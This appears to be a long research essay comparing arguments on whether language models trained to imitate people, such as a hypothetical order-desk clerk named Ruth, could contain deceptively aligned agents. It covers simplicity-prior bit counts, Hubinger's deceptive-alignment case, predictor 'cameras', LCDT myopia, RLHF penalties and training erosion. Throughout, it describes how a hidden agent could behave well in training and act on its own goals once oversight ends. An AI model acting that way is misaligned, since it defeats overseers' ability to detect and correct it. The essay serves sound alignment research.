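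Cohen and Hutter also deny that any person has ever acted optimally in the dangerous sense. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is trying very hard, but is easy to distinguish from someone who first takes over the world to make sure the wording comes out right. They think the argument confuses ordinary competence, which resembles the training data, with total control, which the imitator is supposed to have learned from that data.

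They also consider a version that they don't attribute to Krueger, in which the human planner and the unlimited one differ by only a small edit, so a messy learning system might settle on the wrong one. They reply that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, regardless of how close they are to a better one, so an advanced learner will probably make any small edit that improves the fit.

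All of this depends on the data containing situations in which the two planners would act differently. Ruth has not taken over the world, but that is weak evidence about what she wants, because she never had the chance. An unlimited planner confined to her order system might not have had the chance either. Its behaviour in the data would probably still have differed from hers, since a superhuman planner looking ten years ahead should find uses for a customer email that Ruth never thought of.

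### The price of a limit

An instruction to look no more than 1,000 steps ahead must specify the number 1,000, which takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. Dropping the limit saves those bits, so before seeing any data a simplicity prior would favour the unlimited planner by about 1,000 to 1. The advantage may be smaller than this, because over an endless future the rewards of many different plans add up to infinity, so they can't be ranked by total reward. The usual remedy is to give later rewards less weight, and specifying a discount factor of 0.999 per step takes about as many bits as specifying the limit.

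Suppose that Ruth's records contain 10,000 choices between two options, that the limited planner predicts all of them, and that the unlimited planner gets one wrong. To allow for its mistake, the unlimited planner must set aside a probability of one in 10,000 for errors, and its loss is then

$$\log_2 10{,}000 \;-\; 9{,}999 \times \log_2 0.9999 \;\approx\; 14.7 \text{ bits}$$

A single contradiction thus costs more than the missing limit saved. Ten of them would cost about 114 bits.

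People are less regular than this, so a choice that contradicts a program's prediction counts less against it. Suppose Ruth does what the limited planner recommends 80% of the time, and both programs allow for this. Her choice is evidence about which planner is right only when the two disagree. In those cases, a choice that follows the limited planner counts $\log_2(0.8/0.2) = 2$ bits in its favour, and the opposite choice counts 2 bits against it. On average, each disagreement counts 1.2 bits against the unlimited planner.

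| How often Ruth follows the limited planner | Average loss to the unlimited planner per disagreement | Disagreements needed to cancel 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.5 bits | 2 |
| 80% | 1.2 bits | 9 |
| 60% | 0.12 bits | 86 |

Even if Ruth were rather erratic, a hundred disagreements would be enough to distinguish her from the unlimited planner. Krueger could answer that a horizon limit is the smallest part of the difference between human and superhuman planning. People also have biases, habits and rules of thumb, and leaving out all of them might save 10,000 bits. At 80% regularity, about 8,300 disagreements would cancel that saving. Three years of order-desk messages might not contain that many, but the text used to pretrain a large language model surely does.

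Pretraining also gives the network a model of people that includes their limits, so Hebbar's single call doesn't have to describe those limits separately. The unlimited planner would have to be shorter than the call and the description of Ruth combined, which is much harder than being shorter than a human planner written out in full.

### When the records cannot tell them apart

The unlimited planner keeps its 10-bit advantage if the limit never affects a choice. If every recorded task ends within 1,000 steps, both planners plan to the end of every task and recommend the same actions, so a million more such records would not reduce the advantage. Their recommendations can differ only when somebody gives the imitator a longer task.

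A limit on how much a person wants can stay hidden in the same way. Perhaps Ruth would be content with 500 parcels a day, but the warehouse has never sent more than 200. In her records she always prefers more parcels to fewer, just as someone with no limit would. The records also don't show how she would respond to temptations she never faced.

A network trained on text has evidence about such things beyond Ruth's records, because its training data also describes millions of people who retire, turn down promotions and decide that they have enough. Krueger's argument is therefore strongest for an imitator trained from scratch on narrow records, such as the logs of a machine that performs one short task. It is also stronger when the demonstrator isn't human. In chess, for example, anyone can collect the moves of an engine that plays far better than people, whereas nobody can collect records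 of optimal human conduct. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which networks trained on the judgements of strong engines reached grandmaster level without searching through future moves.

### How well strong planners predict people

Chess also lets researchers count how often people's moves differ from a strong planner's. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared human moves with those of two leading engines, Stockfish and Leela. No version of either engine matched more than about 46% of the human moves at any skill level tested. Maia, a family of networks trained to predict human moves, matched just over 52% at best. Adding tree search, the engines' method of examining possible continuations, made Maia's predictions worse.

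The version of Maia trained on the strongest players in the study beat the best engine at predicting human moves by five percentage points. If each extra correct prediction were worth only one bit, that lead would cancel a 10-bit saving in 200 moves, or a few games. Newer models have widened the gap without search. Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves without it. The previous best model scored 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it, so a suitable kind of search doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but it adds very little.

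These results show that a superhuman planner fits human chess badly. They leave open whether an imitator contains something stronger than the people it copies that is held back by a removable limit. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a single network that predicts the moves of players at a given skill rating. They collected more than a million positions in which it blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. Simple classifiers that read the network's internal state could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters, to choose the best move. At the lowest ratings, accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

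In this network, imitating a weak player looks like having stronger knowledge and restricting its use, much as Krueger imagined planning with restrictions added. But ordinary imitation training kept the restrictions in place, because a network trained on weak players' records is penalised for playing too well. Removing them took further training on a different target, which fits Cohen and Hutter's reply. The comparison is limited because Maia-2 also had to predict strong players, so it needed the stronger knowledge anyway. Recognising a threat is also not the same as planning, and the network's highest setting covers players rated 2000 and above, a level that the engines far exceed.

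Language models sometimes make an error like the one Krueger describes. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. When the researchers asked about monkeys instead, the predictions became less rational and came closer to the humans' choices. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found a similar drift between OpenAI's o3 and its successor GPT-5, whose judgements about how games would pay off moved towards game theory and away from people's judgements.

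Greater capability doesn't always have this effect. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as how to update on evidence, but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for one.

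All of these models had gone through post-training, so their errors may not come from imitation. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well models predicted people before and after post-training, using 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and other multi-round games. The models trained only to predict text did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In single-round games, the post-trained models won by about four to one, and their predictions there were closer to the game-theoretic solution. The paper concludes that post-training pulls predictions towards how people should act, which would make it a likelier source of the excess rationality than imitation. The post-trained models also won by about two to one on choices between gambles, so training only to predict text had not produced an exact model of people either.

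## Is a model with its own long-term goal simpler than a predictor?

The records provide evidence against Krueger's unlimited planner every time it disagrees with Ruth. A deceptively aligned model copies Ruth only to protect a long-term goal of its own, but if it copies her well, it makes no more mistakes in training than an honest imitator. More records of the same kind therefore can't distinguish the two, and the comparison depends on which program is shorter. Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that the deceptive program is shorter for complicated training goals, though he thinks prediction may be an exception.

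### The goal, a pointer to it, or some other goal

Hubinger imagines engineers who train a model towards a complicated goal, in situations so varied that the model must fully understand the goal to get a perfect score. When training is less varied, a model can get a perfect score without that understanding. In one experiment, trainers wanted an agent to collect a gold coin, but it learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen. Moving the coin exposes this error, and Hubinger assumes that the engineers have exposed all such errors.

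Suppose the company wants its network to run the order desk well by the company's standards, regardless of what Ruth would have done. Hubinger compares three kinds of model that could score perfectly.

| Kind of model | Objective stored in the weights | What it works out when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The company's full idea of good service | How to provide it |
| Corrigibly aligned | A pointer, such as "whatever the owners want" | What the owners want and how to provide it |
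| Deceptively aligned | Any long-term goal, such as "as many paperclips as possible, for ever" | That serving the company for now protects this goal, and then what the company wants and how to provide it |

He treats the length of each model as a sum:

$$\text{length} = \text{world model} + \text{planner} + \text{objective}$$

All three models need to understand the world and to plan, so he assumes the first two terms are about the same for each and compares only the objectives. The internally aligned model has to store the entire goal. The corrigibly aligned model stores the shortest pointer that picks out the goal correctly in every situation. Both get longer as the goal gets more complicated. The deceptively aligned model stores only the shortest long-term goal there is, and that length stays the same whatever the company wants. So once the company's goal is complex enough, the deceptive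 model should be the shortest.

The deceptive model has the shortest description even though it has the most to work out, because description length counts only what the weights contain. The model's conclusions about the company exist only in its activations, the temporary values that a network computes for each input. Working them out takes computation, so Hubinger accepts that a bias towards fast programs would work against deception. He doubts that such a bias would last, because the smallest networks that fit their training data tend to do badly on new data.

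Hubinger also makes the argument by counting. Only one goal is exactly the company's, but a deceptive model could have almost any long-term goal and behave just as well in training. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the right pointer takes 30 bits and each long-term goal takes 40. Any single deceptive model is then about 1,000 times less likely than the corrigible one, but if there are a million such goals, the deceptive models together are about 1,000 times more likely. Hubinger thinks that comparing the shortest model of each kind usually approximates the full count well.

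### Whether the deceptive model needs the pointer too

Robert Kirk, discussing the talk in 2022, objected that a deceptive model also needs a way to refer to the training goal. Its planner must conclude that it should do well at this particular task for now, so its world model needs a concept of the task. If the world model already contains that concept, a corrigibly aligned model can use it as its objective, and referring to it should take about as few bits as referring to paperclips. If not, the deceptive model has to add the concept and loses its advantage in simplicity.

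Hubinger partly answers this in his talk. "What the company wants" could mean what the head of the company says, what a particular supervisor says or what a certain computer records, and these nearly always agree. A model whose pointer to what the company wants is slightly wrong keeps following it even after learning better, as a duckling that has imprinted on a human keeps following the human. A deceptive model has no such fixed pointer, and its own goal gives it a reason to revise its idea of what training rewards as soon as it learns more.

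This answer shows that the right pointer takes some bits to specify, but perhaps not many. Choosing the right one from 1,000 candidates in the world model takes about 10 bits if all are equally easy to refer to. The deceptive model's long-term goal also adds complexity. Kirk doubted that making a goal long-term is as simple as Hubinger suggests, because the planner and world model must be able to handle the distant future. Some aims that a model picks up in training, such as wrapping up a task when time is short, also make little sense without an end point.

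So it is uncertain which of the two is simpler, and by how much. If the predictor is the more complex one, Hubinger thinks that training several models and combining them might overcome a gap of 10 bits, but a gap of 10,000 might require a fundamentally different way of training. In the discussion he said he would be surprised by a gap of only one or two bits in either direction.

### When the order of learning matters

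The length comparison assumes low path dependence, meaning that training reaches much the same simple solution whatever the model learns first. Hubinger leans slightly towards this view, but he also describes what could happen under high path dependence, where the solution depends on what the model learns along the way.

In that story, a model starts with proxies, which are rough aims that correlate with good performance. The order-desk network might first learn to keep the queue of unanswered messages short. Training then improves the model's proxies and its knowledge of the world together, through whichever changes reduce the loss fastest. To become internally aligned, the model would need perfect proxies before it understood that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for a complicated goal, because improving a nearly correct proxy brings smaller and smaller gains while the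 model still has a lot to learn about the world.

The model will therefore probably reach a point where it knows more about what the company wants than its proxies reflect. Training could close this gap by replacing the proxies with a pointer and then repeatedly correcting the pointer. It could also extend the proxies into long-term goals, so that the model aims to keep queues short for ever. The model's existing planner would then work out that pleasing the company for now serves those goals, and everything the model knows about the company would immediately improve its score. Hubinger considers this second path shorter. Once the model is on it, the proxies no longer affect its score, so training would hardly correct them.

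Kirk questioned whether the gap would arise. If a model's aims use the same concepts as its world model, better knowledge of the company should improve the aims too. The scenario also requires that the model understand training well enough to plan around it. Cohen and Hutter argue that continued training would gradually weaken a hidden agent anyway.

### Why prediction may be different

Both stories depend on the intended goal being complicated. If it is very simple, a simple long-term goal is barely shorter to specify, if at all, and the model's proxies don't have time to fall behind its knowledge. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that predicting the next token is such a goal. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text is in knowing about the world, and a deceptive model needs that knowledge too. Once a model has it, the instruction to output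 what will probably come next should be almost trivial to encode.

The goal "satisfy human preferences" is different because even a perfect world model leaves open whether a person's preferences are what she says, what she chooses or what she would choose after thinking it over. An internally aligned model would have to store those preferences, and a corrigibly aligned one would have to store where to find them in the world model. A deceptive model only needs to work out, when it runs, which words will make its overseers press the reward button.

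Suppose, again with invented figures, that the shortest long-term goal takes 30 bits. If a pointer to human preferences takes 100 bits, the deceptive model leads by 70 bits, an overwhelming advantage under a simplicity prior. If the instruction to predict takes 15 bits, the predictor leads by 15 bits, or about 33,000 to 1. Hubinger and colleagues make the weaker claim that the prediction goal is competitive in length with the simplest long-term goals, without showing that it is shorter.

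They also consider what else a capable language model might be doing internally. They doubt that it could simulate one author at a time without a wider model of the world, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect training to remove crude goals such as writing grammatical sentences, because predicting the text itself scores better. A model with any goal other than prediction must either lose accuracy or predict well as a means to that goal, so a deceptive model is the only serious alternative to the various kinds of predictor.

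Two other features of pretraining count against deception. Pretraining rewards nothing beyond the next token, so the model would have to acquire a concern for the future as something extra. And situational awareness, a model's understanding that it is a model in training, helps it little in predicting text. A reader of *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, the forum version of this argument, objected that situational awareness helps more as developers filter their data more strictly, because knowing how they filter then improves the model's predictions. The reply was that situational awareness matters in pretraining, but less than in training where the model acts directly in the world.

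In 2022, Hubinger gave rough odds that reflect this distinction, though he asked readers not to take them too seriously. He put the chance of deceptively aligned models at about 80% if reinforcement learning in complex environments is the first route to AI that transforms the world, and at about 30% if language modelling is. But he also gave a 70% chance that language modelling would eventually produce a deceptively aligned model if developers scaled it up without limit. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* gives far lower odds for models that developers pretrain on text and then train to follow directions.

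### The predictor's camera

Hubinger and colleagues themselves raise a complication. A predictor must predict a particular stream of data, so it needs a rule that connects the state of the world to what appears in that stream. They call this rule the model's camera. For a language model, the camera covers everything between the world and the training text, including what people post online, which pages a program collects, which of those pages the developers discard, and how software splits the rest into tokens. Ruth's replies reach the network through the company's log, so the bug that turns code 120 into 12 is part of the camera.

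A good world model will include how people collected past data, so the predictor's extra length comes from extending the rule to new cases. Once the network's own answers go into the log, the rule could pick out what Ruth would have written, what the log will actually contain, or what it would have contained if the company had never installed the network. The predictor must contain enough information to specify which of these it predicts.

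The shortest solution may be a model that weights every process that might have produced its data by how well that process fits. Hubinger and colleagues call this a general inductor, and they think it is dangerous because some of those processes are simulations. If the model assigns a high probability to its data coming from a simulation, whoever runs the simulation can influence its predictions by choosing what the data will show. Ruling this out requires giving the model a description of a physical camera, which takes extra bits.

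A deceptive model could avoid storing that description by working out, in each new case, which extension of the camera would bring it the most power, and acting accordingly. Hubinger and colleagues worry that "do whatever gets you the most power" might be the most compact way to describe a camera that looks sensible in training.

They reply that a deceptive model needs a camera too. A model whose goal is more paperclips must be able to count them in any state the world might reach, so it needs a rule for whether a half-melted or simulated paperclip counts. Which model is simpler therefore depends on which camera takes fewer bits to describe, the one that shows the training data or the one that shows progress towards the hidden goal. This assumes that the step from camera to output takes about the same number of bits in both models, which may understate the deceptive model's complexity. A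 predictor only has to output what its camera will probably show, but a deceptive model has to search for actions that change what its camera shows.

The deceptive model still has one advantage, because it can have whichever long-term goal is shortest, while the predictor's camera has to match the data. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest collecting the data as simply as possible. The company could copy Ruth's messages straight from her outbox, without the faulty log or any filter that keeps only the replies customers liked. They also suggest training a separate model of the camera and placing it on top of the main predictor, perhaps with a strong bias towards fast programs. But developers filter data because doing so gives better models, so a simpler camera may mean a worse model.

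### The cost of ignoring the future

An agent that chooses its outputs to serve a prediction goal also needs a rule that keeps it myopic. Without one, it might aim for accuracy over the long run, and Hubinger and colleagues note that such an agent might be deceptive. Hubinger had already studied how complicated a rule for myopia would be.

An agent following causal decision theory uses a diagram of what causes what to choose the action with the best causal consequences. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes a variant, "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT), which changes the diagram at the moment of choice. LCDT cuts the last link in every path from the agent's decision to a decision by any other agent, including the same agent later on. It replaces the lost influence with a fixed guess about what the agent at the other end will do. The deciding agent then chooses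 as if nothing it did could affect anyone's decisions.

One test problem for LCDT rewards an agent for matching a human's choices over several rounds. The agent knows what the human will choose in every round but the last. In the last round, the human copies the agent if all of the agent's earlier answers were wrong, and otherwise picks one of two actions at random. Suppose there are nine early rounds worth 1 point each and a last round worth 100. An agent that matches the human in every early round expects 9 + 50 = 59 points, and one that fails them all on purpose gets 100. An agent using ordinary causal decision theory would therefore fail on purpose. An LCDT agent assumes that its early answers can't affect the human's last choice, so it matches the human in every early round.

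In another test, the agent can't tell whether an overseer is watching. Misbehaving under supervision gives a small reward and ends the game, while waiting to misbehave until it is unsupervised gives a larger one. An LCDT agent always misbehaves immediately. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because engineers could then see the bad behaviour during training and correct it.

The drawback is that an LCDT agent can't ask someone to open a door, because it assumes that asking would change nothing. Shimi and Hubinger therefore propose using such agents mainly to imitate, since matching Ruth's reply doesn't require influencing her. The method also needs labels showing which parts of the diagram are agents. It gives no protection if the diagram represents a person only as a mass of smaller mechanisms, none of them labelled as an agent. An LCDT agent can also make long-term plans that don't work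 by influencing other agents' decisions, such as building a factory.

One reader objected that an LCDT agent deciding whether to burn someone's kite would have to believe both that burning destroys the kite and that its owner is just as likely to fly it afterwards. Hubinger accepted this, since the contradiction appears only when the agent chooses and shouldn't affect an agent that only imitates. The same reader pointed out that the agent could still change what other people's decisions lead to, for example by predicting which of two buttons someone will press and swapping the wires behind them. The reply was that the agent would have no reason to hide what it had done, so engineers should be able to catch it in training. Another reader suggested that a hostile agent could simulate 1,000 copies of the LCDT agent and reward them for a particular action through a simple mechanism that doesn't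 count as an agent. If the LCDT agent thought it might be one of the copies, it might take that action.

Imitation may have these problems too. A faithful simulation of Ruth behaves like an agent. If the LCDT agent labels the simulation as an agent, it will assume that no adjustment can affect what the simulated Ruth decides, so it can't sensibly improve the simulation. If it leaves the simulation unlabelled because each part is simple, it could leave the real Ruth unlabelled for the same reason. Hubinger agreed this was a real concern and hoped that better mathematical tools for dividing a decision into parts would help.

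He still took LCDT to show that specifying myopia need not take more bits than specifying what an agent is, and he expected to find shorter definitions. But nobody has worked out how many bits the concept of an agent takes, and the bound is useful only if LCDT does make an agent myopic. A simplicity prior also wouldn't favour LCDT's rule that an agent ignore its influence on others. A network's outputs can't change a fixed set of records, so an agent that follows the rule and one that would exploit its influence can fit those records equally well. The rule adds length without improving the fit, so engineers would have to find some other way to favour it.

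### How reinforcement learning could remove the advantage

The arguments so far for prediction apply to pretraining. Developers usually then train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of the model's outputs to determine a reward and makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The result may still be a predictor, but of one kind of text, such as the replies of a very helpful assistant. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, because on this view RLHF conditions the original predictor, much as a prompt does. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail.

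With high path dependence, the danger comes from the predictor's existing ability to work through long-term plans. After pretraining, it uses this ability only to predict what people will write. During RLHF, it might begin by predicting a helpful assistant in full, including the assistant's own planning. But the reward no longer requires it to predict everything else. Training could remove most of the model of the assistant and connect the planning directly to the output, which would turn the predictor into an agent.

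With low path dependence, the problem with RLHF is how much information the weights must store. A prompt specifies which text to predict, so the weights don't need to store that information. After RLHF, the weights must describe the right sort of helpful assistant, which could take many bits. A deceptive agent with a simple goal could omit that description and work out at run time what will earn a high reward. This restores the advantage a deceptive model has when the goal is human preferences.

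Ordinary fine-tuning on Ruth's replies also has to store a description of her in the weights, but that description may be short. Hubinger and colleagues expect fine-tuning on recorded data to be mostly fine, since it continues the same kind of training. They are more worried when the data include the model's own outputs, or when developers select examples for high reward, because no simple recording process then accounts for the data. If the company kept only the replies that led to repeat orders, its fine-tuning would be closer to reinforcement learning, even though the loss was the same.

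One remedy is to mix pretraining data into the later training, so that the network must remain a general predictor. Another is a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original predictor. If training finds the best policy under such a penalty, the probability of a reply $y$ to a message $x$ becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

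where $\pi_0$ is the original predictor, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original predictor as the prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose two replies are equally likely at first and one earns 1 point more. With $\beta = 1$ it becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with $\beta = 0.1$ about 22,000 times.

Hubinger and colleagues think that, if this result holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the conditioning hypothesis true. But the formula describes only the probabilities of outputs. A deceptive agent that had worked out the same probabilities would receive the same reward and penalty, so the formula can't rule it out. The formula also doesn't determine which kind of text the model has learned to predict. Hubinger and colleagues point out that high ratings for helpfulness are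 consistent with predicting either a very helpful AI or an AI that is pretending to be helpful.

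## The case that a good imitator is safe whatever is inside it

Cohen and Hutter argue from behaviour rather than from counting bits, which has not settled whether a deceptive model or a predictor is simpler. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do this.

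They think this shifts the burden of proof to anyone who predicts catastrophe, who should have to make every step of the story plausible. Training an imitator optimises it heavily to be indistinguishable from a human, which they consider a safe target.

Much depends on whether the network imitates Ruth well only during training or also afterwards. If it gave a 1% probability to some reply that Ruth would never send, it would lose about 0.0145 bits on each record, or 145 bits over 10,000 records, so training would tend to reduce that probability. But a hidden agent that misbehaved only after training would add nothing to the training loss. Cohen and Hutter therefore need separate reasons to think that no such agent would form and persist inside the imitator.

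### An agent that models only its own computation

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that very good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about. In Cohen and Hutter's version, a component inside the imitator makes these decisions in order to predict accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so the component tries to get that control. Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting one action is a short-term goal, and they doubt that such control would help with it. Their main reply is about what the component would believe its actions can affect.

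While the network computes Ruth's reply, the component might choose between recalling her last exchange with the customer and recalling the price list. In what Cohen and Hutter call Model N, this choice affects only the rest of the computation, and the model ends when the network produces its prediction. In Model M, the choice changes the state of a computer on Earth, which could affect other things. Both models fit the component's experience equally well, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effects until it finishes. An unusual calculation could have outside effects earlier if it made the hardware malfunction, but the component would have no reason to look for such a calculation until it had already found one.

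Cohen and Hutter argue that Model N is much simpler than Model M, so the component is unlikely to give Model M much weight. They argue that this holds even if the network must already understand Earth, including the computer, to predict people. That understanding covers only what actually happens, but an agent choosing between actions must work out what would follow from each one, including those it will never take. Under Model M, the agent has to find the right computer in its model of Earth and change that computer's state to match each option. The laws of physics don't determine where a world model's inputs should attach, so this connection always takes extra bits.

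They don't estimate how many bits the connection would take. If it took 20, a component with a simplicity prior would give Model M odds of about one in a million. High stakes couldn't make up for such odds, because the most the component could gain is the difference between its present accuracy on one prediction and perfect accuracy. An agent that wanted endless paperclips would have no such limit on its gains. The connection might take fewer bits, though, in a network trained on a lot of text about data centres and the training of language models.

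In 2023 Yudkowsky made the related argument that a system able to simulate a human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and that it only returns a plan. If the network simulates Ruth planning to buy computers by email, the result is a list of unsent emails in memory. Running the routine would carry out the plan only if the actions it chose from were writes to the network's own memory, and imitating Ruth never requires that. Hebbar relies on much the same distinction when he says that the simulated Ruth's deliberation is not a decision point.

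Cohen and Hutter also answer the worry that a general inductor might come to believe its data come from a simulation. In a version that alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016, intelligent beings broadcast data that resemble our world, hoping that a predictor will take them seriously, and then insert a few well-timed errors that serve their interests. The beings would have to pick our world from some range of important, exploitable worlds. A rival hypothesis is that the data come from a random world in that range, with no beings involved. Both hypotheses must specify the world and where in it the data come from, but the first must also describe the beings and their scheme, so Cohen and Hutter think the rival is shorter. They add that if it weren't, people should believe that a demon is feeding them their own experiences.

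### Would training wear a deceptive agent away?

A deceptively aligned agent must believe that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs in training affect how its parameters change, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. Cohen and Hutter deny that an agent would have these beliefs automatically. A network trained on records never observes its outputs affecting the outside world, so an agent inside it need not assume that anything exists after the next update. The agent can also plan without any concept of itself. Hubinger's sum of world model, planner and objective would therefore need an additional term for these beliefs when applied to the deceptive model.

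That extra term counts against the deceptive model, but it doesn't show that an agent with a goal in the outside world would lack these beliefs. An agent that wants paperclips and believes only in Model N has no reason to imitate Ruth, so it would score badly and training would change it. Among agents with such goals, training would favour those that hold these beliefs. The records could also come to support Model M. If the company logs the network's replies and later trains on them, the new records will show customers reacting to what the network wrote.

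Cohen and Hutter's second argument is that training would damage the agent even if it held all the right beliefs. A deceptive network must contain a part that works out what Ruth would do, which they call the subimitator. The agent's job in training is to start the subimitator and approve its answer. It can never refuse, because a refusal would raise the loss and lead training to change it. They write that "a rock could do that," and they expect training to replace the agent with a constant "yes" and reuse its parameters for something more helpful, such as spotting exceptions to Ruth's habits. To prevent this, the agent would have to keep the gradient, which determines each update, close to zero for all of its parameters, but it can only choose between yes and no.

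A simple formula helps to show how strong this pressure might be. Let $g$ be the degree to which the agent approves the subimitator's answer, so that the network's output is

$$\pi = g\,\pi_{\text{Ruth}} + (1-g)\,\pi_{\text{other}}$$

If the agent always approves with great confidence, small changes to its parameters hardly change $g$, so the loss puts little pressure on them. If $g$ is a sigmoid, a standard function for such switches, the gradient through it is multiplied by $g(1-g)$, about 0.0001 when $g$ is 0.9999. A very confident agent would have some protection that Cohen and Hutter don't discuss.

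Two other pressures would remain. The agent's internal signals vary from one message to the next, so training can strengthen any connection that lets them improve the prediction. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight that receives no other updates falls to about 37% of its size after 100,000 steps and to less than 0.01% after a million. Erosion therefore seems likely, but its speed depends on the training setup.

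The argument is weaker when the agent and the subimitator share weights. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that it is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. If only some of the agent's parameters also serve the subimitator, they say, the argument still applies to the rest. They compare an agent that lies entirely within the subimitator to a network trained to name both the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If engineers stop training the network on recordings, it will gradually lose its ability to name artists as training adjusts the shared parameters to suit pictures. They argue that training would likewise gradually remove the decision about whether to imitate.

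The analogy works because naming artists takes skills that naming the subjects of pictures doesn't, but a deceptive agent may need very little that imitation doesn't. Imitating Ruth requires knowledge of people and some ability to follow their plans, so training will preserve both. Only the agent's goal and the connection from planning to output would get no support from training, and on Hubinger's account the goal may be very short. The argument also assumes that the agent does nothing useful beyond approving answers. If it directs attention as well, a constant can't replace it, although its goal still doesn't help with imitation. So with shared weights there is still reason to think training wouldn't maintain a hidden goal, but less reason to expect it to remove one before engineers stop training.

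### Could small steps lengthen a short horizon?

Wheaton thinks pretraining is very unlikely to produce a deceptive agent. Gradient descent favours only changes that reduce the loss on the current examples, and Wheaton argues that deception requires both a long-term goal and an awareness of being in training. Gaining a little of one therefore doesn't push a model that has neither towards deception.

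Wheaton then considers a model that already knows it is in training and has a wrong but short-term goal. Deception pays only if the model values what it can achieve after escaping oversight more than what it could achieve before then. Suppose, for illustration, that it could achieve the same amount at every step, that a million steps of training remain, and that it multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor $\gamma$. Deception then pays only if

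$$\gamma^{1{,}000{,}000} > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This requires a discount factor above about 0.9999993, which corresponds to a horizon of about 1.4 million steps. Lengthening the model's horizon from 10 steps to 11 leaves it far below that, but gives the model slightly more reason to sacrifice the current prediction for a later one. That raises the loss, so Wheaton expects training to shorten the horizon again.

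One reply to Wheaton's post was that pretraining could produce long-term goals precisely because they lead to good performance through deception. The disagreement is largely about whether a model has to pass through the intermediate horizons. It would not have to if training in effect draws whole programs from a simplicity prior, as Hebbar assumes, or if later training connects a predictor's existing ability to plan to its output, as Hubinger and colleagues fear. For later training, Wheaton argues instead that a pretrained model already understands what it means to follow directions within ethical limits, so fine-tuning can aim it at that concept before a long-term goal develops.

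### What a faithful copy would do with power

Even a perfect imitator is only as safe as the person it imitates. When a preprint of Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared on a discussion forum in April 2024, a reader who agreed with its conclusion questioned its main argument, saying that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to. The same doubt applies to Ruth's records.

The reply was that people's desire for resources tends to level off. Someone given $10 million would be unlikely to take large risks to turn it into $10 trillion, and very few people would want an extinction that killed their own family. The critic agreed that most people wouldn't want extinction, but expected more than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could. The critic also thought imitators would be safe mainly because they would lack godlike powers, rather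 than because they had good motives.

Cohen and Hutter's claim about extinction holds up better here than their claim about control. A copy's power also depends on how people use it. A company could run thousands of copies of Ruth at many times her speed, and nothing in her records shows how she would behave in that position. The choice of demonstrators matters too. If one person in 100 would abuse such power, a company running imitators of 1,000 randomly chosen people would have about ten imitators that would abuse it, even if every copy were faithful.

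Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), who include Cohen, think that a model that learns to imitate what people write would plausibly pick up human drives such as self-preservation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes a predictor designed to avoid imitation. Software would rewrite most of the training text as records of who claimed what. "Ruth wrote that the parcel left on Monday" would then be an observation, while "the parcel left on Monday" would be a hypothesis to which the predictor assigns a probability. The predictor's training signal could not depend on the effects its answers have once it is in use.

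Under the assumptions Bengio and colleagues make, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, multiplied by the greatest factor by which training could raise that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect the product to be small, but they do not estimate either quantity. Their paper lists requirements for the rewriting software but does not include a finished method.

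### An imitator that stops learning

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), by Cole Wyeth, treats imitation as a gradual way of copying a mind and favours it as a route to safe AI. But Wyeth suspects, contrary to Cohen and Hutter, that large neural networks are not safe imitators by default. One reason is that predicting a person can be harder than simulating one. A simulated Ruth has some private train of thought $z$ and then writes a reply. Log loss instead asks for the probability of the reply $a$ that she actually wrote to a message $x$:

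$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, z)$$

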